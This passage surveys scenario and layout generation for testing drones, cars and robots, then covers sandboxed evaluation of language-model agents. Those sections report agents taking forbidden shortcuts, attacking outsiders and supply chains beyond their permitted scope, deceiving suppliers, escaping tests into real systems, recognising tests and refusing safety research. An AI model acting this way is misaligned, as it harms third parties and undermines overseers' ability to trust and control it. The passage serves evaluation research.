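In 2025, a generator did very well without evolutionary search. Shrinah and Eder (2025) based it on an idea of how the drone fails, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*. A first obstacle pushes the drone away from the goal, and the drone turns back towards the goal after passing it. A second obstacle, at right angles to the first and 1.75 times as long, keeps the drone from swinging wide, so it has to correct its course close to the first. The generator picks random sizes and angles within this pattern.

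According to the diagrams in Tessolve's *Model based UAV test case generation* (2025), a quick, rough simulator then estimates how close the drone will come to an obstacle. Only layouts with an estimate below 1.5 m go to the full simulator, and only those that stay below 1.5 m there enter the final set. When Shrinah and colleagues recalculated the 2025 ranking, this tool finished ahead of the five others from that year. A good account of the two steps that lead to the failure seems to have mattered more than a sophisticated search.

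The competitions leave out one kind of sequence failure. A test earns no points if the drone flies back and forth in front of the obstacles until time runs out, without getting close to any of them. Shrinah and colleagues recorded 73 timeouts in 900 of their own simulations and did not count them as critical. Some of those flights may just have been slow. But scoring that gives no credit when a drone never arrives won't guide a search toward such failures. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, count an immobile car or an unfinished mission as a failure in its own right.

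### Predicting the result before simulating it

Shrinah and colleagues then replaced the rough simulator with a small neural network. It takes the ten numbers that describe two obstacles and predicts how close the drone will come to them. They trained it on simulations of one straight flight. To use the network for another mission, they pick a suitable segment of the route, rotate and shift it to match the training flight, and then reverse the rotation and shift on the finished layout.

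The tool generates many random layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted distances. It then swaps in others that increase variety and still have a predicted distance below 1.5 m. The full simulator checks the final list.

In the training data, 265 of 2,716 layouts (about 10%) brought the drone within 1.5 m. With the network's guidance, 375 of 900 layouts (42%) did so across three competition missions. The comparison is not exact because the percentages come from different missions, and it leaves out the simulations used for training. Training and search together took 3,616 simulations, in which random generation at the original rate would find about 350 such layouts. The network is therefore worthwhile only if testers reuse it on further missions, which it is designed for.

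Its predictions get worse on those missions. The root-mean-square error was 0.50 m on the kind of flight used for training, but 0.71 m, 1.35 m and 1.46 m on the three competition missions. The error was smallest on the mission that crosses the obstacle area once and largest on the one that crosses it three times. Shrinah and colleagues suggest that the later crossings matter, because the drone can meet the same obstacles again on a different leg. The largest error is almost as large as the 1.5 m threshold, so the predictions can't replace the simulation, but they are still useful for choosing which layouts to simulate.

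The 2026 scoring also shows that varied layouts do not always lead to varied flights. It measures *input diversity* by how much ground the obstacles cover together and how much they differ in size. *Output diversity* is the average distance between each flight path and the one most similar to it, after stretching the two in time to line them up. The table gives the values for the three missions.

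| Tool | Confirmed failures | Input diversity | Output diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 10.7 / 6.9 / 8.6 | 4.1 / 3.1 / 3.1 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 39.1 / 16.9 / 32.8 | 2.7 / 1.4 / 2.4 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 9.8 / 16.7 / 4.7 | 23.3 / 14.4 / 39.6 |

Shrinah and colleagues had the most varied obstacles, but their drone flew nearly the same path every time. They suspect this was because the obstacles were small and the placement zone was narrow. TLQD produced very different flights but far fewer confirmed failures. Intelligent-UAV-Gen ranked first because half of the ranking depends on failures. Flight variety is probably a more useful measure than obstacle variety for exposing failures that unfold in different ways, since two layouts that lead to the same flight test the same sequence of decisions.

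### A car with a neural controller

Elimelech and colleagues rely on the fact that a system can't react to an obstacle it hasn't sensed yet. If the tester moves an obstacle near the end of a track, the first part of the drive stays the same, so their method returns to the last moment before the system could sense the change and simulates only from there. Although the search reuses parts of earlier runs, the obstacles never move during a test, so every result is a fixed layout.

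The approach is called *meta-planning* because it borrows algorithms that robots use to plan their movements. Each node of a search tree holds a complete layout and the drive it produced. To extend the tree, the algorithm picks a node, shifts some of its obstacles and simulates the part of the drive that changes. The version that performed best is based on rapidly exploring random trees (RRT). In 80% of steps, it extends the node whose drive came closest to a collision. In the other 20%, it generates a random layout and extends the node most similar to it, which keeps the search from getting stuck.

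The system under test was a simulated car that had to reach the end of a winding track without touching the edges or any of three round obstacles. A neural network steered the car using laser scans. It was trained with reinforcement learning on many random tracks until its behaviour stopped improving. The search could move the three obstacles but not change the track. Tracks came in three lengths, and failures were harder to find on longer ones.

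Elimelech and colleagues compared the method with uniform random placement, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation. Each method made 20 attempts per track. The table shows the average number of layouts tested before the first failure, followed by the number of control steps simulated.

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
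| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Random tree, without a score | 112 / 3,354 | 133 / 6,537 | 197 / 12,673 |
| RRT, comparing layouts only | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |
| RRT, comparing layouts and drives | 72 / 2,397 | 88 / 4,524 | 120 / 8,250 |

On the long track, the simpler RRT version needed about a third as much simulation as random placement. Most of the saving came from testing fewer than half as many layouts. Reusing earlier drives also helped, cutting the average length of a simulation from about 91 steps to 68. Comparing the drives as well as the layouts guided the search a little better on the two longer tracks, but the extra simulations this required cancelled out the gain.

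With only 20 attempts, some of the differences may be luck. Random placement stops at the first failure, and the number of layouts this takes has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of 240 is uncertain by roughly 50 either way. The genetic algorithm's 211 lies within that range. The simpler RRT version's 110 is well outside it, so its advantage on the long track is probably real, but the gap between 57 and 84 on the short track is not convincing.

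The genetic algorithm may also have been at a disadvantage because it worked with only four layouts at a time. Bayesian optimisation needed considerable adaptation because it requires a fixed number of continuous parameters. Elimelech and colleagues say that, in their experience, different approaches suit different problems, and they do not claim that meta-planning will always perform best.

Some of the layouts may also have been too hard for any driver. The track was 1.6 units wide, and the car and each obstacle were 0.2 across. Three obstacles side by side can leave gaps of only 0.25, which a car would have to enter almost perfectly straight. The method also measures closeness to failure by the distance to a collision. The car must also reach the end of the track, so stopping permanently in front of an obstacle would be a failure too, but this score doesn't steer the search towards layouts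 that make the car stop.

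## Fixed environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly picks a tool and reads the result until it finishes a task. The tools might send emails, search the web or run computer commands. A tester can still fix a layout in advance by building a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment with chosen files, accounts, permissions, instructions and a task.

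| On a test course | In a sandbox |
| --- | --- |
| wall or barrier | missing tool, password or permission |
| mission goal | the task in the agent's instructions |
| test objective | behaviour the tester watches for and doesn't mention |
| waypoint | a step the agent should need in order to finish |
| bypass path | a way to finish without that step |

Suppose the tester wants to see an agent check an order before it refunds a customer. The tester leaves the price out of the customer's email, intending to make the agent open the order record to learn how much to refund. But the agent may instead find the price in an old log file the tester forgot about, or guess it.

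The tester can't search for every such bypass, because nobody can list all the moves of an agent that writes and runs its own programs. Withholding a tool may not remove a move, since the agent may be able to build a substitute. Without a complete transition graph, the tester can't guarantee, as exact synthesis does, that every successful run has passed the waypoints.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often agents leave the intended route in cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and a defined path to the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic used shortcuts or forbidden actions in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, with 67 of 475 runs. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated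 monitor may have missed cases. Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable, since the models described such behaviour as wrong less than half the time, so a tester has to examine the record of the run to know whether an agent passed the waypoints.

### A vending machine business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether agents can keep a simple business going for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Using a tool advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

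Only part of this environment is static. The starting money, the fee and the machine stay the same, and a formula calculates sales from prices, weekdays and weather. The suppliers are reactive because GPT-4o writes a new reply to every email.

Each model ran five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, while the one human who tried the task reached $844. But every model had runs that derailed, usually in the same way:

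1. The agent orders goods and receives an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it treats the goods as delivered, although they may arrive later in the day.
3. It tells a second agent, which handles the physical work, to stock the machine, and gets an error.
4. Instead of checking again later, it sets out to solve a problem that doesn't exist.

In the shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the agent declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent spent about 1,300 messages typing its tool calls as ordinary text, which had no effect.

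This is a failure sequence, like the car that never finishes parking. Ordering goods and asking someone to stock them are both sensible actions, and checking the inventory again that afternoon would have fixed the mistake. The delivery delay acts much like a waypoint, because an agent must order goods and wait for them before it can sell anything, though Backlund and Petersson don't present the delay as a deliberate trap.

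The final score is a poor way to detect this failure. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing and still ended with $476, more than GPT-4o's average of $335. An agent that stops trading early loses little except the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson therefore also read the transcripts and recorded when sales stopped.

Vending-Bench also examined whether the agents derailed because their memory was full. An agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) of its history, plus any notes it looked up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. With so few models, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The gaps between the two days for individual models are more convincing evidence against this explanation. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after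 its memory had filled, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled.

GPT-4o mini sold much less when it started with $100, but removing the daily fee didn't increase its sales. Without the fee, the agent tended to wait for the next day over and over. Making an environment more forgiving may therefore expose a different failure.

The latest edition, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a full simulated year and scores the final bank balance. By design, suppliers may try to exploit the agent or go out of business, and deliveries may arrive late, as Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515 by September.

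These averages don't show how many runs derailed, and a high balance can come from behaviour that a tester would want to catch. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the results of six runs for each of three newer models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Scoring runs only by money rewards this behaviour as well as good pricing.

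Other groups have since built similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of vending operations, lists simulations of a supermarket, single online shops, and up to four online shops that share a warehouse. Andon Labs also runs an Arena in which several agents operate machines at the same location. That environment is reactive throughout, because each agent's prices affect what the others can earn.

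### A network with 32 steps

The closest counterpart to a list of waypoints is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI has experts arrange its ranges as chains of steps that an agent should complete in order. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole chain, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 was the second, finishing in 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

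If an agent succeeds in two of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 3% to 56%. Counting completed steps gives more information than counting finished runs, because it distinguishes an agent that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3.

The range's static design makes it easier than a real network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A finished run therefore shows that the agent can complete a long sequence of actions, but not that it could do so against active defenders.

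AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route to the goal, so the tester fixes only the start and the goal. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

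A setup error complicates these results. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first getting through the outer part of the network. In grid terms, the layout contained an edge that its designers didn't know about, even though a security company had helped AISI build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design. A simple path search on a transition graph would have found that edge. AISI now plans to test starts outside and inside the network separately.

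### Scenarios written by a model

Building a range takes experts a lot of work, so testers increasingly have language models write the scenarios and play the environment. Anthropic open-sourced one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI used its own version of Petri.

| Part | What it does | Static or reactive |
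| --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | describes the scenario and the agent's starting position | static: a model writes it before the run |
| Auditor | a second model that invents the result of every tool call | reactive |
| Operator's reply | answers any question from the agent with the same sentence | static |
| Judge | a model that reads the transcript and classifies what happened | takes no part in the run |

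AISI gave a model guidance on what such scenarios contain and which situations tend to bring out the behaviour, then asked it for 100 seeds. Most seeds start with a summary of work the agent has supposedly already done. This puts the agent many hours into a task without anyone simulating those hours, and gives the tester close control over the starting state.

The auditor can return a run to an earlier point and try again, for example after the agent has noticed a mistake in the simulation. Falsifiers that branch from a saved moment in a drive work similarly. The test is harder to repeat than one with concrete barriers, because the auditor may invent different files and people in two runs that share a seed and starting state.

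Testers can reduce that variation by fixing more of the environment in advance. According to AI Tech Connect, Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated the tool results in an AISI study of whether models would sabotage safety research, but it worked from eight real research codebases that AISI had rewritten to look like internal Anthropic projects. The study put four models through 270 scenarios. Nexairi Mentis reports that the study found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to help with the research.

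Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, takes a description of one behaviour, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often it occurs. Faster generation leaves people with more transcripts than they can read. AISI has released Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

### Counting actions outside the rules

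AISI based its test of GPT-6 Astra on recent incidents in which agents had attacked real outsiders during security evaluations, much as vehicle testers build scenarios from crash records. In each scenario, the agent has to solve a difficult security challenge and receives a list of the networks it may attack. It starts by reading a summary in which all earlier attempts have failed. The internet appears to be available, though it isn't on the list.

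In these environments, the tester deliberately leaves the forbidden route open. A sandbox without internet access would block that route and so hide whether the agent respects its limits. The tester invents every website and person, so the agent can take the forbidden route without harming anyone.

AISI ran each seed five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. It recorded how far each run got through a series of increasingly serious stages, from looking up an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project. GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Some runs ran out of turns at an earlier stage,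 so a higher limit might have produced higher rates.

AISI also singled out the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. The model reached the last stage in 26 of 50 runs on those ten. If the overall rate of 29.2% covers all 500 runs, including these scenarios raises it only slightly, since the rate on the other 90 is about 27%.

When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions for those ten scenarios, the number of runs that crossed the limits fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour evidently depended on how clearly the tester had stated the limits.

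The operator's fixed reply also mattered. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. An automatic message always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the agent treated this as approval. A human operator could have refused. AISI points out that such automatic messages are standard in agent evaluations, so the test is realistic for an unsupervised agent, but it reveals less about how the agent behaves when a person answers its request.

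OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can be right because OpenAI drew on tasks from its internal coding work, whereas AISI wrote scenarios to bring out one kind of misconduct and removed a safeguard. Neither test's rates apply to the models in general, because they depend on the scenarios used.

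### Agents that recognise the test

A language-model agent that identifies its environment as a test may act differently than it would in real use, even if nobody has revealed the test objective. Detecting the test would make little difference for a self-driving car on a test course, because the car would still have to steer around the barriers.

GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether parts of AISI's environment were real, and sometimes said it was attacking because they weren't. If that was the true reason, the 29.2% figure overstates what the model would do outside a simulation. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the difference between the models comes from this, and they note that the stated reason may be an excuse. In one run, the agent called a string fake for having 63 characters instead of 64, though it had 64. In others, it attacked targets it had earlier described as probably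 real.

An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test would lead the tester to underestimate the risk. Comparing runs in which the agent mentions a simulation with runs in which it doesn't is not enough to show whether recognising the test changed its behaviour, because the two groups may differ in other ways and an agent may recognise a test without writing so. AISI's tools missed some such remarks by GPT-6 Astra when they read whole transcripts, so AISI switched to checking each message separately. It also gave the auditor small programs for details that language models tend to get wrong, and more turns to correct its mistakes.

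Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in November 2026, relayed Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2 on Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled from the published paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales, which matches Backlund and Petersson's description of their formula. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came twelfth. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers. Publishing a fixed environment lets other researchers check it, but later models may train on the description.

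Even in an unpublished sandbox, an agent can find out where it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on AISI's research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Realistic tool results alone would not have prevented this, because the clues were in the platform around the task.

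### Actions that reach real systems

A badly isolated sandbox can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, whereas a badly placed barrier on a test course usually spoils only the test. In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal security evaluations. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Help Net Security attributes the Anthropic case to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

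AISI also had an incident that month. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered it along with findings from another independent tester. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases, across 10 runs, in which an agent had acted outside the limits of the test. Seventeen cases came from about 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other 2 came from one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

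According to OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The agents therefore did not have to break out of a closed environment. Their instructions named the networks they could attack but included no rule about using the internet. The software developer Simon Willison finds the outcome entirely unsurprising, given the open connection and the disabled classifiers. AISI's later simulation partly supports him. An explicit rule would probably have prevented many such actions, but 4 of the 49 simulated runs with a clear rule still ended in an attack on an outsider.

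An impossible task may make a test more dangerous. In the AISI study of shortcuts, one model used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. According to The Decoder, AISI had misconfigured the task so that nobody could solve it. Graebener and colleagues keep a path to the goal open when they test robots. With an agent that can invent new moves, this is also a safety measure, because blocking every permitted route may lead the agent to try a forbidden one.

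AISI has since tightened internet access and added monitoring that can flag or stop out-of-scope actions as they happen. According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute is also reviewing its test designs so that containment doesn't depend on a model staying within its limits. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protects outsiders, but those runs can't show whether the agents would have stayed off the internet if they had been able to reach it. A full simulation can test this safely if the auditor's simulated internet is convincing enough for the agent to treat as real.

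## Choosing which sequences and layouts to test

Even with a good method for producing layouts, a tester can build only a small fraction of the possible tests. Six waypoints allow 720 orders, and many different layouts may force the same order. The tester therefore needs a list of sequences worth testing and a rule for picking a few of them.

### Where the sequences come from

Traffic law is a convenient source of sequences to test because it already links situations to the behaviour they require. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules of the Virginia driving code written in temporal logic. One rule applies when a car is behind a bicycle at a safe distance and later in front of it. The tester can use these two situations as the test objective and judge the car on whether it keeps its distance while overtaking. The logic can express 110 of the 114 traffic rules in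 the code that apply to a self-driving car. But lawmakers wrote the code for human drivers, so it probably doesn't cover some failures of autonomous systems, such as endlessly pulling in and out of a parking spot.

Hazard analysis starts from a possible harm and works back to its causes. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to identify *triggering conditions*, which are circumstances, such as an arrangement of obstacles, that turn a system weakness into a hazard. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) note in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an established hazard analysis method, can produce many scenarios, but only a small portion are unusual. Testers can also take sequences from the system's own code, as Kim and colleagues did when they extracted 80 scene transitions from Apollo.

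### Scenarios from crash records

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, collects reports of crashes involving automated cars. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) turned these reports into tests for one driving program in a simulator.

Parashar and Fan began with 2,295 crashes and dropped those whose written accounts were withheld from the public, which left 1,911. They then kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because these movements are easy to reproduce in their simulator. Each template combines a road type, the vehicles' movements and whether there is a work zone. The records contain 14 of the 25 templates they allow.

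An algorithm sorted the 235 crashes into 20 clusters by template and by the wording of the account. GPT-5.2 then produced one scenario per cluster in three steps:

1. Rewrite the account, leaving out details such as the date and replacing anything the simulator can't stage.
2. Convert it into settings for the simulator, such as the map, the speeds, the gaps and the other vehicle's behaviour.
3. Run the scenario, then adjust the settings to bring the vehicles closer together.

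Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched their template completely. Four of the 20 led to a collision before any adjustment, and all four contained a work zone, where the driving program often hit the cones. GPT-5.2 had included the work zone by mistake in one of these four. One round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles in 14 of the other 16 scenarios.

Only 9 of the 235 crashes happened in work zones. A tester who drew 20 records at random would have had about a 44% chance of getting no work-zone crashes. Clustering made the tests much more likely to include this rare but revealing situation.

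The method has several weaknesses. The simulator's limits excluded most of the records. When an account contained nothing useful, GPT-5.2 invented one, so the resulting scenario is based on little more than a template. The reports also cover only the moments before a crash, so they are a poor source of long sequences. In one scenario, the program braked early and moved unsteadily although the other vehicle was a safe distance away. Minimizing the smallest gap between vehicles doesn't help find this kind of failure.

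### Layouts proposed by language models

Hodge and colleagues had language models propose static layouts directly. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers a simulated robot, which has to visit numbered tiles along the wall of a round room in ascending order while avoiding obstacles. The robot knows this order, so it is part of the mission goal rather than a hidden test objective. Each layout specifies up to 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, in addition to five obstacles that are always there.

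Two language models small enough for a laptop work in a loop:

1. One model writes four layouts, based on descriptions of the room, the robot and its requirements.
2. The other model criticises them, and the first revises them.
3. The robot attempts each layout 50 times in the simulator.
4. If it completes at most 45 runs, hits more than 24 obstacles in total or visits fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the program requests similar layouts. Otherwise, it requests one unlike the recent ones.

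Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones. The robot completed 82% and 80% of its runs in the random sets, and a smaller share in the language-model layouts. The two worst layouts had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start. In the original version, the robot had 144 collisions and ran out of time twice in 50 runs. In a revised version with fewer obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions but ran out of time 15 times, so a tester who counted only collisions would have considered the revised layout easier.

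The comparison doesn't show how much the arrangement of the obstacles contributed. The language models usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random sets often used smaller numbers. A longer sequence in a more crowded room is harder regardless of how the obstacles are arranged. A random baseline with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been fairer.

The language models' layouts also covered a narrower range, with obstacles mostly along eight directions from the centre, and some broke the limit of 10. One triggering condition that Hodge and colleagues report is a gap narrower than the robot in front of a tile, where even a perfect navigator might fail. They recommend the method as a supplement to random generation.

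### Covering the possible orders

Suppose a robot can visit six waypoints, A to F, in any order. If a failure depends only on which of two waypoints comes first, two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair. The first test can use any order of the six, and the second uses the reverse, so whichever waypoint in a pair came first now comes second.

A failure may instead depend on the order of three waypoints. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ordered triples, such as "A, then C, then E". One test covers 20 of them, one for each choice of three waypoints out of six. The tester therefore needs at least six tests, and six are enough only if no triple appears in two of them.

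Ten tests are certainly enough. They consist of these five orders and their reverses:

```
D F C A B E
E F D B C A
A F E C D B
B F A D E C
C F B E A D
```

Waypoints A, B and C, for example, appear in the order C-A-B in the first row, B-C-A in the second and C-B-A in the fifth. Each of the three is in the middle once, so the reversed rows supply the other three orders. The same is true for any three waypoints.

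A set of tests like this is a *sequence covering array*. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) defines it as a set of event sequences in which every sequence of t events appears at least once, possibly with other events in between. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) credits the underlying idea to Kuhn and Higdon.

The number of tests needed to cover every ordered triple of waypoints grows slowly as the tester adds waypoints. With 20 waypoints, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders but only 6,840 ordered triples. A random order misses a given triple with probability 5/6, so 49 random orders miss an average of 6,840 × (5/6)⁴⁹ ≈ 0.9 triples. Because this average is below one, at least one set of 49 orders covers every triple.

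Covering all triples doesn't guarantee finding every failure that involves three waypoints. If a robot fails only when it goes directly from A to C, a test that visits B in between won't reveal the failure. The earliest form of the method also allowed each event only once per test, according to *Testing Reactive Systems Using Behavioural Programming, a Model Centric Approach* (2021). Such tests miss failures in which a system keeps returning to the same place. *Generalized Coverage Criteria* uses automata to define what the tests must cover, and an automaton can describe repeated visits.

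Fixed layouts can't force every order. The tester has to remove the impossible orders before building the array, and the reverse of a useful order may be among them. If a triple appears only in impossible orders, the tester needs a reactive environment to cover it.

### Covering the ways to trigger a requirement

A requirement of the form "if this happens, do that" can have many triggers, and a good set of tests includes more than one. Saha and colleagues split each driving rule into a precondition (the trigger) and a postcondition (the correct response). They then list the rule's *configurations*, which are the distinct ways to satisfy the precondition.

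One rule applies when the car starts to follow another vehicle too closely. At that moment, the car must be too close to the other vehicle, in the same lane and behind it. At least one of these conditions must be false at the step before, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 configurations for that step. Four of them are physically possible. For example, the car might close the gap within its lane or change into the lane just behind the other vehicle.

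Saha and colleagues measure coverage in three ways:

| Criterion | What it counts | Possible total for this rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cov₁ | configurations that occurred in at least one simulation | 4 |
| cov₂ | configurations in which exactly one fact changed | 3 |
| cov₃ | whether any configuration occurred | 1 |

The second criterion matters because a fault in the handling of one fact can stay hidden if several facts always change together.

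For each configuration, STADA creates a starting scene and plans routes for the car and the other vehicles. During the run, it adjusts the other vehicles' speeds to keep them near the car. The environment is therefore partly reactive, and it only makes the trigger more likely, whereas a computed layout forces it.

Saha and colleagues tested two driving programs on nine preconditions, which have 15 possible configurations in total. They compared STADA with three baselines. Two placed vehicles at random, one using the same number as STADA and the other ten times as many. The third, ScenicNL, used GPT-4 to write scenarios from English descriptions. The results, shown in the table, were the same for both driving programs.

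| Criterion | STADA | Best baseline (ten times as many vehicles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cov₁ | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| cov₂ | 11 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| cov₃ | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

These numbers support the claim that STADA achieves more than twice the coverage on cov₁, the finest criterion. However, two similar rules about following too closely account for 8 of the 15 configurations. On the other 7, STADA covered 5 and the best baseline covered 2, so the advantage doesn't depend on those two rules.

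Saha and colleagues also claim that STADA matches the best baseline with one-sixth as many simulations. STADA passed the baseline's final coverage after 10 to 12 simulations, while the baseline ran 80. But coverage under the other methods levelled off, so the baseline may have needed fewer than 80 simulations to reach its final coverage.

The baselines were fairly weak. Random traffic doesn't target any particular rule, and ScenicNL produced working code for only three of the eight rules it received, so it ran 36 simulations instead of 80. Saha and colleagues knew of no other tool that generates tests directly from this kind of formula.

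STADA missed two preconditions completely. The first required two vehicles to arrive at an intersection within the same twentieth of a second. When Saha and colleagues required only that both be there eventually, STADA succeeded. The second required the car to overtake in the opposing lane, which neither driving program had learned to do. Walls could block every other route, but these programs would probably have stopped instead of overtaking.

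All of these figures measure how often the situation arose, not how often the car handled it badly. This kind of coverage ensures that the tests included situations in which a rule could fail.

### Merging two tests into one

Tests on a real course are expensive, so a tester may want to combine two tests into one run. In *Formal Methods for Test and Evaluation*, Graebener (2024) uses *assume-guarantee contracts* to work out when this is possible. A contract is a pair (A, G), meaning that a system guarantees G as long as its environment satisfies A.

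Each test has two contracts. The system's contract states what the car may assume about its surroundings and what it must do, G_sys. The test objective's contract has no assumptions and describes the behaviour that the tester wants to observe, G_obj. If each G stands for the set of runs that satisfy it, the merged test has

G_obj = G_obj,1 ∩ G_obj,2  and  G_sys = G_sys,1 ∩ G_sys,2

where ∩ means the runs that belong to both sets. The merged test makes sense only if at least one run satisfies everything. *Pacti* (2023) describes the standard merging of contracts in similar terms, as a way to handle several viewpoints that must hold at the same time.

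Graebener's example has three tests of a car on a straight road. The car may drive at up to four cells per step in good visibility and up to two in poor visibility.

- Test 1: stop for a pedestrian on a crosswalk in poor visibility.
- Test 2: stop for a pedestrian on a crosswalk in good visibility.
- Test 3: brake from top speed to a standstill within the permitted distance.

Tests 1 and 2 can't be merged, because visibility can't be good and poor at once. Tests 1 and 3 can't be merged either, because a car that obeys the limit in poor visibility never reaches top speed. Tests 2 and 3 can be merged into one test, in which a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk in good visibility when the car is driving at four cells per step and is exactly its braking distance away.

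If the car fails this merged test, the tester doesn't know whether it saw the pedestrian too late or braked too weakly. Graebener also defines how to split a test, partly to help with diagnosis. The tester can run tests 2 and 3 separately to see which one fails. If the car passes both, the fault may lie in the combination. A slow detector may do no harm at moderate speed, and good brakes may stop the car if it starts braking in time, but the same brakes may not stop it from top speed when the detector is slow.

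A merged test can also hide a fault when the car passes it. Suppose the car has to wait for another vehicle and a pedestrian. If both are in its way at the same time, a car that has not detected the pedestrian still stops for the vehicle. In Graebener's version, the car has to wait for the vehicle first and then for the pedestrian, so it can pass the test only if it detects both. The merged test therefore needs a timing condition that neither original test had.

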